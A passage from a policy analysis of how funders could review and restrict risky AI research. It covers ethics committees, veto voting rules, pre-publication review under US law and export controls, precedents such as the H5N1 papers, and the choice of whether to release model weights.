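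The panel's written comments are better evidence than the survey because they do not depend on respondents' memory or politeness. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised at least one ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. The panel clearly added something, although not all of these issues were necessarily important.

A funder could run a stronger test fairly easily. After choosing which projects to fund, it could send a random half of them through the review. A year later, it could ask outsiders to rate every project's plans for preventing misuse, without telling them which projects the panel had reviewed. It could also send some proposals to two panels and compare the concerns they raise. Based on the first year, Bernstein and colleagues expected different panelists to show similar levels of concern, but they wanted a proper study of whether panelists would worry about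 the same things.

Researchers were surprisingly open to giving the panel more power. Survey respondents generally agreed that it should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and none disagreed more than slightly. In the interviews, 11 people supported this, though five of them wanted the panel to try hard to improve a project first. Some engineers feared that funders would start adding up scores for scientific merit and social good. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have, since it would face no consequences if a project it approved went wrong. At least one panelist had wanted to veto several projects.

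By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Researchers had complained that the original instructions were vague, so the staff added common risks and sample remedies. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, an undated set of instructions, says HAI's leadership settles any deadlock and describes the panel as "a coach, not a reviewer". The review is still a condition of funding in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a competition for about 25 grants of up to $75,000. HAI lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

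Misuse also comes up more often. The 2024 letter reports a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of HAI projects. In the first year, only ten of the 35 seed applicants mentioned dual use in their statements, and panelists newly raised it for eight projects. Some of the increase may come from the new instructions, which prompt applicants to consider misuse, and some from the spread of generative AI. A committee that coaches applicants can usefully discuss a risk that appears in 61% of projects, but a committee with a veto could hardly stop them all, so it would need a much stricter test of which risks were serious.

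NSF could not simply copy the arrangement. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom because a researcher can seek funding elsewhere. This is a fair point about one university's internal grants, but, as they partly acknowledge, it would be much weaker if NSF imposed the same review nationwide. NSF would also have far more proposals to read. The Stanford letter suggests adding one or two reviewers with the right expertise to NSF's existing merit panels, which would take less time than creating a separate system.

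### Committees in Germany, the European Union and the United States

Germany has a national network of local advisers on security-relevant research. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, called on research institutions to set up ethics committees for such research and formed a joint committee to support them. More than a hundred institutions have since named a committee or a contact person. Researchers in any field who see a serious risk of misuse can ask their local committee for an opinion on the project. Also in 2014, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a stricter system that would legally require researchers to consult a national commission about the riskiest biology. Parliament did not adopt it. The voluntary approach suits a country whose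 constitution protects freedom of research, but it does little to catch risks that researchers fail to see in their own work.

The European Union makes ethics review part of its funding process. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research program, fill in an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI and potential misuse. Independent experts screen the proposals that the European Commission wants to fund and examine the more difficult ones in greater depth. The Commission can then write the experts' requirements into the grant agreement and check compliance during the project. Under the program's rules, it must reject or terminate a project that proves ethically unacceptable. The European system therefore has the formal power that Stanford's panel lacks, but the Commission holds that power and the experts only advise.

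Before the 2024 policy, a US federal committee reviewed some of the riskiest pathogen research. Under a framework from December 2017, funding agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services had to refer a proposal to this department-level committee if they reasonably expected the research to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The committee then advised the agency on whether to fund it. It reviewed only three projects in more than five years.

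Three is a low number, but that does not prove the system failed, because few laboratories do such work and some may have avoided it to escape review. The more serious problem was that the funding agency decided which projects to refer. NIH did not refer the bat coronavirus experiments it supported in Wuhan, because its staff judged that they fell outside the definition. Whether or not the staff were right, the public had to trust the agency's own judgment. In 2023 a federal advisory board recommended a broader definition. An AI funder would face the same problem if its own program managers chose which projects went to a committee.

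### The Risky Research Review Act

In March 2025, Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would take the final decision on high-risk life sciences grants away from funders and give it to a new independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to the summary on GovInfo (2025), the government's publishing site, no federal agency could fund such research without the board's approval. Applicants would have to attest whether their work was high-risk, and agencies would have to check their answers. Agencies would also notify the board of their other life sciences awards, so it could look for high-risk projects the agencies had missed.

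The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would have the President appoint nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Apart from the director, all would come from outside government, and nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. No more than four members at a time could have worked for any of five named agencies or their contractors. Members could serve two four-year terms. The President could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or incapacity, and would have to explain each removal to Congress within ten days.

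A board member who does high-risk research would have a potential conflict of interest, which the government's ethics office would examine. The board might then exclude the member from a discussion or remove them from the board. Under a similar rule for AI, many of the people best able to judge an advanced model would have a potential conflict, because they build such models for a living. Excluding them from cases involving their employers or competitors would be more sensible than keeping them off the committee.

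The bill would authorize $30 million a year for ten years, according to BillTrack50. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by 8 to 1 in September 2024, according to *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, a bulletin from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. The same committee approved the current bill by 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that September, and this was still its latest step in August 2026, according to the bill tracker Modern Action. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

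### Five votes out of eight

The most detailed voting rule for AI research comes from Sahoo and colleagues, who offer a sample charter for a university veto committee. Its eight members have equal votes: three faculty researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a legal expert. Stopping a project takes five votes. Any committee member, any faculty member or an outside community representative can ask for a veto. The committee then has 30 days to decide, and it must publish its decision and reasons.

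The five members who are not faculty researchers could therefore veto a project even if all three researchers objected, but the researchers need only one other member's support to prevent a veto. The two community representatives can start a case but cannot veto a project on their own. This is odd, because Sahoo and colleagues argue elsewhere that affected communities should hold the veto directly.

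A simple calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each member, judging independently, has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless project and a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous one. The binomial formula then gives the chance that at least *k* of the eight members object.

| Votes needed to stop a project | Harmless projects stopped | Dangerous projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
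| 1 | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 99% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 5 | 1% | 81% |

If any one member can veto, the committee stops nearly everything. The charter's rule does much better. Of the roughly 40 dangerous and 500 harmless projects in the earlier example, it would stop about 32 dangerous ones and five harmless ones. Requiring four votes instead would stop about five more dangerous projects and 23 more harmless ones. A funder might well accept that trade-off if a "stop" usually meant adding safeguards, but probably not if it meant losing the grant.

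The charter requires five of the committee's eight votes for a veto, apparently regardless of how many members attend. If two members are absent, five of the remaining six have to object, and the chance of stopping a dangerous project falls from 81% to 42%. The charter should therefore set a minimum attendance or provide substitutes.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the danger of letting one person decide for a group. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and reveals it at a conference. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone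 will overestimate it enough to act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should give weight to what the others think, for example by following a majority vote.

Giving every member a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Requiring five votes reduces the influence of any one member who is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The original problem returns when there are many committees. Suppose five universities each propose the same dangerous project, and each has a committee that stops such projects 81% of the time. If the committees decide independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one lets the project through. Once a university publishes its model, any refusals elsewhere achieve very little. An equally reliable national committee, deciding once for all five, would let the project through only 19% of the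 time. This is a strong argument for handling the most dangerous projects nationally, at least when anyone can copy the result.

All these figures depend on members judging independently, which they generally don't. They read the same documents, hear each other's arguments and may share a profession. At the extreme, if all eight always agreed, the committee would stop 70% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones, whatever the voting rule.

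More realistically, the members would all rely on a memo written by an administrator. Suppose the memo leaves out the danger in 30% of dangerous cases, so that each member has only a 20% chance of objecting, the same as for a harmless project. In the other 70%, the danger is plain and each member has a 90% chance of objecting. Each member still objects to about 70% of dangerous projects overall, but the five-vote rule now stops only about 70% of them instead of 81%. Nearly all the dangerous projects it misses are those with bad memos. Adding members would not help, because they would read the same memo. The committee would do better to have two people write separate accounts of the project and to have members record their views before they meet. Stanford's panelists do something like the second when they score proposals before discussing them.

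The charter also lets a researcher appeal a veto to a university board that includes outside experts and community representatives. The board can reverse the veto for an error of procedure or fact. Sahoo and colleagues say elsewhere that researchers should also be able to argue that a veto is disproportionate, but their sample procedure doesn't include this ground for appeal. The committee would revisit every veto once a year, which might help a researcher whose project can wait, though AI can change a lot in that time.

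### A model that assumes its result

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model, which they call a toy model, to show why ethics reviews fail without a veto. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete restraint. Without a veto, its payoff is

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

where r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage from military work, the second is the prestige of behaving well, and the third is the cost of restraint. The default values are β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6.

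The institution's payoff is highest where a little more restraint would neither raise nor lower it, which gives γ − βr̄ − 2κr = 0. If all institutions behave alike, r equals r̄, and there is very little restraint without a veto: r = γ/(2κ + β) = 0.3/2 = 0.15.

When there is a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set restraint equal to the level the veto enforces instead of calculating it, so a veto that enforces 0.9 gives a restraint of 0.9. Their conclusion that a veto works is therefore one of their assumptions. The default enforcement level is zero, so switching on the veto and changing nothing else would lower restraint from 0.15 to zero.

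The model treats responsibility in a similar way. Without a veto, the enforceable share of responsibility shrinks as more people become involved, and is about 13% for a chain of six. With a veto, it is 100% by definition. The model multiplies this share by the level of restraint and the amount of ethics documentation to get the proportion of harm prevented. With full documentation, this is about 2% without a veto and 90% with a veto that enforces restraint of 0.9.

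The model does not even support the claim that competition wears down restraint, because it predicts that an institution will show more restraint when its competitors show less. The advantage from military work is proportional to competitors' restraint, so an institution does best to choose a restraint level of r = 0.25 when its competitors show none, and r = 0 when they show complete restraint. This could make sense if institutions profit mainly by taking work that others refuse, but the paper describes the opposite, with less scrupulous rivals undercutting the careful ones.

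The equations don't account for the possibility that a committee misses a danger, blocks a harmless project or falls under someone's control. The list of parameters includes a shared cost for enforced governance, but no equation uses it. The worry about competition is still reasonable, but the model provides no evidence that a veto would solve it.

### Capture, paper committees and funders' interests

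If a committee can stop research, people have a reason to try to control it. Sahoo and colleagues accept that a government could use a veto to suppress studies of its own wrongdoing, as governments have done in the name of national security. They argue that some risk of abuse is acceptable because the alternative is no governance at all and certain militarization. But there are other options: Stanford's panel has changed some projects without a veto, and a funder could limit a committee's power to the release of a few kinds of model.

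Their practical safeguards are more convincing. They would limit the veto to a few listed uses, mix the membership, publish decisions, allow appeals, invite international observers and give each veto an expiry date. But the list of uses needs careful drafting. Their sample trigger joins conditions with "and" and "or" so loosely that it could cover any publication that "explicitly discusses weapons applications". A hostile committee could use it to block a paper that warns about autonomous weapons.

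Mixed membership also does little good if one person chooses all the members. Under the charter, suppressing a project requires control of five votes, but protecting one requires only four, and a university keen on defense money may easily find four friendly members. The Risky Research Review Act partly addresses this with fixed terms and limits on removal. However, the President would still appoint all nine members, and President Trump has challenged similar limits at other agencies in court. The Act's protections would still be stronger than those in the 2026 grant proposal, under which political appointees would check applications against the President's priorities. For a university committee, the funder could require that different bodies, such as the faculty senate and an outside professional society, each choose some of the members.

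The opposite danger is a committee that meets but never changes anything. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that too gentle a review can become "ethicswashing". NIH has long experience with this problem because it requires grantees to have biosafety committees for genetic research. A draft policy summarized by NIH (2026) would require each institution to sign an assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve every four years. The institution would have to post its committee's membership and all its incident reports on a public website, and use a standard template for minutes. To save time, one member could approve certain kinds of lower-risk work alone.

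An AI funder could copy most of this. Standard minutes would at least let outsiders compare committees, though they can't show whether a discussion was any good. Counting vetoes would not help much either. Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 proposals in its first year, but its requests to the researchers show that it was not a rubber stamp. The funder should ask how often a committee changed a project and whether the researchers kept their promises. It could also occasionally send each committee an invented proposal with a hidden danger to see which committees notice it.

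The funder also has a stake in the decision, since an agency that has chosen a project wants it to succeed and may have defended the program to Congress. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* for moving final approval of risky pathogen grants from NIH to an independent commission. The three referrals under the 2017 framework make this a reasonable demand. Stanford has a milder version of the problem, since the funder, the panel and the applicants all belong to the same university. One of the researchers behind the review was a dean who supervised some of the applicants and panelists, so he or she did not help analyze the survey data.

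Independence also has a drawback. A board whose only job is to prevent disasters may reject too many projects, because it will be blamed for accidents but not credited with cures. The funder understands the science better and has a reason to care about the benefits. For most AI projects, it would be enough to let the funder decide, as long as it has to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the committee's advice, leaving out any dangerous details. The committee should be able to call in any proposal, as the Senate bill would allow, because a funder that controlled referrals could avoid the committee's objections by not referring a project.

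A binding veto makes more sense for the few models that could help someone cause mass casualties, where one wrong approval could do more harm than many wrong refusals. A national committee should hold it, for the reason shown by the five-university example. Even then, the funder would first have to describe those models clearly enough that committee members usually agreed on which models qualified.

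## Review before publication

A committee with a binding veto still needs to know what it can block. The rescue drone's researcher could post her paper, code and model weights the same afternoon she finishes her project. A funder that wants to examine them first could ask for anything from a courtesy copy to the right to forbid publication. In the United States, the stronger demands conflict with a 1985 presidential directive and can make it hard to keep foreign students on a project.

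### From a courtesy copy to a ban

| Form of review | What the researcher must do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Send the funder a copy before release | The researcher |
| Advisory comment | Wait for comments and consider them | The researcher |
| Delay | Hold the results for a fixed period | The researcher, once the period ends |
| Redaction | Remove the details the funder names | The funder, over those details |
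| Power to forbid | Get permission to publish | The funder |

Giving the funder notice takes very little effort and lets it warn anyone the results might endanger. Advisory comment helps when the researcher has overlooked a danger and would act on it if told. A delay is useful only if somebody can use the time. If a team finds an attack that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, 90 days might be enough for the companies to fix them, but waiting achieves little if nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Redaction works when the dangerous details can be separated from the findings and there is some way to get those details to the people who need them.

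Advice, delays and bans are easy to confuse in practice. A delay without a deadline can have the same effect as a ban, and researchers may not feel free to ignore advice from the agency that will judge their next proposal. A grant condition should therefore state how long the funder has to respond and what happens if it doesn't.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first practical methods of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. NSF had helped pay for the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was used to having cryptography nearly to itself.

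In April 1977, NSA officials visited NSF to discuss its cryptography grants. The NSA had suggested that it alone had the legal authority to fund such research, but NSF could find no law to that effect. NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals and kept the funding decisions for itself.

That July, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that speakers at an upcoming conference might break the arms export rules. MIT paused mailing its paper to people who had asked for copies. At the conference in October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' results himself, because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1980, the NSA offered to fund part of a proposal that Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the MIT method, had sent to NSF. Adleman refused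 the money because he feared the NSA would classify his results, and NSF eventually paid for the work.

By then the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted some form of review before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, with one member dissenting. Authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but the author could publish regardless. The dissenter, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed any restraint on research outside government. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device,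 then withdrawn the order after protests.

Some cryptographers took part, and the NSA asked for changes to very few of the papers it saw. Authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit, so the small number of objections is weak evidence of how many papers the NSA would have liked to stop. The system did let the NSA raise a specific concern with an author without threatening prosecution.

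It is also doubtful that a stronger system would have achieved much. British government cryptographers had secretly invented a version of the MIT method in 1973, and outsiders rediscovered it only four years later. Other secrets lasted longer. IBM's designers knew about an attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, built a component of the US data encryption standard to resist it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics published the attack around 1990, about 16 years later. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath, 2020) uses this component as an example of the value of openness, saying that it created unnecessary risks, which led to the discovery of the attack, but the history is better evidence that secrecy can last. A funder deciding whether to suppress a result would need to know whether outsiders would soon rediscover it, and in 1977 nobody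 outside the intelligence agencies could have known that.

### Directive 189

The argument soon widened from codes to all of science, because US officials believed the Soviet Union was collecting American technology. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that much technology had leaked, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The Reagan administration largely accepted this conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189, dated September 21, 1985.

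The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers fundamental research that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. Before making an award, the agency decides whether the work needs to be classified. If it does, the usual secrecy rules apply. If it doesn't, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The agency must also review its awards from time to time to check whether any of the work now needs to be classified.

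Agencies have few options between classifying research and leaving researchers free to publish it. An agency can ask for a copy of a paper or offer comments, since neither stops the researcher from publishing. Compulsory redaction or an open-ended delay would restrict unclassified research, so it would need a basis in statute. Classification is a poor substitute for most AI projects, because only people with security clearances could then work on them. The order that governs classification also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, a condition that work under a contract meets more easily than work under a university grant.

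The exception for statutes is large. Export control laws are statutes, and they cover some unclassified research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole. Congress could also pass a law requiring review of certain AI results, and the directive would not prevent it.

No president appears to have withdrawn the directive. The Defense Department has reaffirmed it several times, usually after its own officials had departed from it. Aftergood (2008) reported one reaffirmation, a memo responding to complaints that restrictions on unclassified research had grown since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a 2010 memo, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, repeated that "classification is the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research,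 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The department reaffirmed it again in guidance released in August 2025. According to a summary by COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the department presumes that its basic research and its applied research on university campuses are fundamental unless the work needs controls. Under the guidance, officials should avoid publication reviews for such work unless a "statute or regulation" explicitly requires them. The directive mentions only statutes, and the difference could matter because an agency can write a regulation without waiting for Congress.

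More recent security measures have focused on people and money. In January 2026, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) announced a ban on research awards to listed Chinese military companies, more spot checks and automated vetting in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, has similar research-security plans, which include continuous monitoring of some funded projects but no review of papers. For now, a researcher with an ordinary federal grant can expect to publish unclassified results without seeking approval. But that expectation rests on a presidential directive, which a president could replace without Congress.

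### The defense approval clause

Defense contracts reverse the default. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about "any program related to this contract", without written approval from the contracting officer. The clause covers conference talks as well as papers. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release and apply the same rule to its subcontractors. The clause was still part of the rules in March 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information* (2016).

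The two exceptions are for information that is already public and for projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, after discussing their scope with the contractor and the researchers. The department revised the clause to address such projects as a way of carrying out its 2008 and 2010 memos (Federal Register, 2013). A university that wants to publish freely should therefore get the determination before it signs, because it would have less leverage afterwards.

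The clause has serious gaps as a model for AI. The contractor must request approval by a deadline, but the officer can take any amount of time to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The clause contains no standard for deciding which releases are dangerous and no appeal. These omissions are tolerable when the government is buying a radar and wants to keep its specifications private, but they would be much harder to defend in a grant to a university, where publication is the main purpose of the work. In 1991, a federal court struck down one such approval clause in a health research contract.

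DARPA promises that its fundamental research awards will be "free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements". It makes an exception for sensitive military details, and it also reserves the right to impose restrictions when national security makes control necessary. That right is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI model, though DARPA would have to be willing to use it.

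The Department of Energy has a less restrictive alternative for some university contracts on nuclear technology. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information* (1994), both parties state at the start that they do not expect the work to involve classified information, and the clause covers what happens if either later thinks it might. An AI grant could similarly have the university and the funder state that they expect no dangerous capability, and require each to tell the other promptly if that changed. The clause would restrict nothing until one of them raised a concern.

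### A laboratory with foreign students

US export rules cover information as well as goods. If a professor in Ohio explains controlled technology to a student from abroad, this counts as an export to the student's country. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) lists the ways this can happen, including conversation and letting a foreign national inspect equipment. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

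Most university laboratories don't have to think about export controls because fundamental research is exempt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the exemption depends on researchers being free to publish without restriction. According to the University of California, research still qualifies if a sponsor reviews papers first and briefly delays them to protect patents or to keep its own confidential information out. It no longer qualifies if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, any clause that lets a sponsor approve publications also disqualifies the research.

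Suppose the rescue drone's laboratory has a professor, an American student, a Chinese student and an Indian student with permanent residency. Under an ordinary NSF grant, all four can share code and discuss the work. If NSF adds a term giving it the right to forbid publication, the exemption lapses when the university signs, even if NSF never uses that right.

The university's export office now has to compare the project's software and technical data with the government's control lists. Much ordinary AI software needs no license for most nationalities, and if that is true of the drone's code, little changes. But the lists include some drone and navigation technology. If they cover any of this project's code, the professor needs a license before the Chinese student can see the controlled parts or hear about them in a group meeting. The government might take months to decide, and it might refuse.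 Meanwhile, the laboratory would have to keep the code in a separate repository and hold some meetings without her. The student with permanent residency could carry on as before. The Chinese student would probably move to another project, since she needs publications to finish her degree.

A condition meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model could therefore exclude a member of the team that built it, for reasons unrelated to the danger. Some of this is avoidable, because the export rules treat research that a team voluntarily submits to US government review as still intended for publication, as long as the team follows any resulting controls. This protects an arrangement like the 1981 one for cryptography, but it is much less clear that it would protect a review that a university had to accept to get the grant.

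Advisory comments should not affect the exemption, because the researchers remain free to publish. It is unclear whether a fixed delay for safety reasons would affect it, since the University of California's explanation mentions only patents and proprietary information. Before imposing such a delay, a funder should get written confirmation from the Commerce Department that the exemption would still apply.

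Limits on who may join a team can cause the same problem. Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy national laboratory, warns its staff that they lose the exemption if they accept restrictions based on citizenship. AI Forge has such limits but also requires the work to be fundamental research. The limits are hard to reconcile with DARPA's promise of no citizenship requirements, and a cautious university would want this settled before signing.

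A note to the exemption says that software can become subject to the export rules once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted. Published software mostly falls outside those rules under a neighboring rule, eCFR's *Published*. If model weights count as software or technology, as seems likely, a laboratory that posts a dangerous model publicly has fewer export duties than one that restricts the model and shows it to a single foreign student. The exemption also covers only what the research produces. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system, it does not cover controlled technology that someone supplies for use in the research. A laboratory that borrowed another team's restricted weights would need to check the rules even if it planned to publish everything it found.

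### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can make recommendations but can't enforce them.

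In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but redact the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The government would send these details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals were willing to consider redaction if the government could set up a way to share the details.

The government could not set up a system in time to share the unpublished details of the two H5N1 bird flu papers with selected recipients. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in many countries and keep the recipients from passing the details on. Export rules applied to unpublished details, and freedom of information law might have forced the government to release whatever it held. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

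The board met again at the end of March with revised manuscripts and new information, including Fouchier's explanation that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, nine or ten months after the teams submitted their work. No one is known to have misused either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet even if publishing was dangerous.

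The strongest legal power over the papers was Dutch export control. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received the license in April. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

The US government also issued its first policy on dual-use biology that March. If other safeguards were not enough, an agency could classify the work, end the funding, or ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily. These options follow Directive 189 closely. Even after an alarming publication dispute, the government did not give itself the power to order a redaction of unclassified research.

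The first recommendation was impractical because the board had assumed that someone could deliver the sensitive details to the right people, but nobody had built a way to do it. For AI funders, this problem is more important than the reversal. A funder that plans to restrict AI results should build a channel for sharing them with vetted users before it needs one.

### What changes when the result is a model

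The flu dispute lasted for months partly because the journals controlled the main route to publication. AI researchers usually post a preprint as soon as a paper is ready, and other teams may be using the work within days. Gupta and colleagues propose expert panels to advise on publication, a record of papers rejected as too risky, and publication requirements that become stricter as the risk rises. Journals and conferences could adopt all of these, but most AI papers would already be public by the time they were reviewed. A grant condition could apply earlier because it binds the researcher instead of the journal.

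Sahoo and colleagues consider a review of 30 to 60 days modest because research projects take years. That is fair for a project as a whole, but a two-month wait at the end could let a rival publish first. A funder could reduce this risk by starting the review while the team is still writing, using early test results.

Other teams often reach the same result soon afterwards, which limits what secrecy can buy. Suppose someone else would publish a given AI result after an average of six months, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. If the first team holds the result for *t* months, the expected delay before the world gets it is

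6(1 − e^(−t/6)) months.

A 40-day hold delays the result becoming public by about 36 days. A year-long hold delays it by only 5.2 months, and a permanent ban by six months. Most of the benefit of suppression therefore comes early, while the harm to the researcher's career keeps growing. This favors short holds with a definite purpose, such as giving companies time to repair their models. The argument is weaker when only one team could have produced the result.

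Releasing a model's weights lets others use it directly, while readers of a paper still need the data, computing power and skill to build it. If a funder is mainly worried about people who could not train the model themselves, it can require the team to withhold the weights but still publish the paper. Other scientists can then learn from the findings and challenge the reasoning, though they can't fully check the results without the model.

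OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It described the model in a paper but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. That August, two graduate students released a copy of similar size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own largest version in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, in *Nature* in May 2024, it also withheld the code and weights, partly for commercial reasons. Another company released a comparable model within about four months.

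Withholding weights therefore works best when training is expensive. The graduate student's virus model takes only a few days to train, so a paper that included his training data and exact method would let many other people repeat it. In a project like his, the data and method are the sensitive material, and withholding the weights while publishing both would achieve very little.

Vetted access is a compromise between releasing a model's weights and withholding them, and how well it works depends on whether approved users receive a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, where people could download them without applying. A host can instead keep the model on a controlled computer and let approved users send it questions or run tests there, much as the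 stricter Biosecurity Data Levels would do with pathogen data. The host can then keep logs and revoke the access of users who behave suspiciously or were approved by mistake.

Some safety research requires changing a model's weights or examining them directly, and anyone hosting the model for outside researchers would have to allow this without letting copies out. Somebody also has to pay for the computers and vet the users after the grant ends. If a funder requires a laboratory to withhold its weights, it should pay for the hosting too. Otherwise, the laboratory will probably keep the model to itself, and outside researchers who might have found its dangers won't be able to study it.

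### Which reading of the Sahoo proposal works

Sahoo and colleagues contradict themselves about whether their proposed veto covers publication. They limit the veto to transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". Their design principles repeat that researchers should remain free to publish, and they make the same point in answer to critics who fear a veto would slow research. Yet their sample NSF clause requires a committee to review work on autonomous systems before publication. In their history of facial recognition, they also list a "publication veto point" among the missed opportunities and suggest that universities could have restricted the publication of DARPA-funded research.

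Most of this is consistent if the committee would read the paper before publication and offer comments, but could block only a license, a partnership or a deployment. The sample clause fits this reading because it doesn't make the committee's view binding. The separate sample regulation makes it binding, even for "research refusal", so it would have to exclude papers explicitly to fit this reading.

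The other reading gives the committee a veto over papers. A veto would conflict with Directive 189 if a federal agency imposed it without a statute, and the laboratory would probably lose its export exemption. It would also be least useful where other researchers could most easily rediscover the results.

The advisory reading is the workable one, but it needs a change for AI. Posting weights on a public website both publishes them and transfers them to everyone, so it is unclear how a rule that exempts publication but controls transfer applies. Sahoo and colleagues treat release to a public repository as triggering the veto. However, in the process they then describe, authors attach conditions of use and the website monitors downloads, but the committee never votes. Public release, which nobody can reverse, is therefore controlled less strictly than an ordinary license.

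A better clause would treat the paper and the model separately. The committee could have two weeks to comment on a paper, and then the authors would decide what to publish. If a model was flagged as dangerous, the university would not release the weights, or the code and data needed to reproduce them cheaply, until the committee agreed. The committee could approve hosted access in the meantime.

This version would still face some legal difficulty. Under Directive 189, the "products" of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and a trained model is plainly a product. The directive also bars restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified research, though a funder could argue that a team can report its findings fully without handing over the model. Agencies could make the term voluntary, as the cryptographers' arrangement was, or ask Congress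 for a narrow statute covering the few models that might help someone cause mass casualties. The Commerce Department would also need to confirm that withholding a model's weights does not remove the export exemption from the rest of the project. Without that assurance, a university with many foreign students would have a good reason to turn the grant down.

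## Certification, monitoring and loss of funding

Suppose a university accepts a grant condition that the graduate student get a committee's approval before releasing the weights of his virus model. He posts them without approval, and the university certifies in its annual report that he followed the terms. The funder then has to discover the breach, establish what happened and choose a penalty.

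### From added conditions to debarment

Federal agencies already have a range of penalties, and an AI condition would rely on them unless Congress created new ones.

| Penalty | Effect on the university | What the agency must establish | Right to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added conditions | More reports or approvals | A reason for concern, such as a poor compliance record | It can ask the agency to reconsider |
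| Withheld payments | Money stops until it corrects the problem | A breach that added conditions can't fix | It can object and submit evidence |
| Suspended award | Work on the grant stops for a time | The same | The same |
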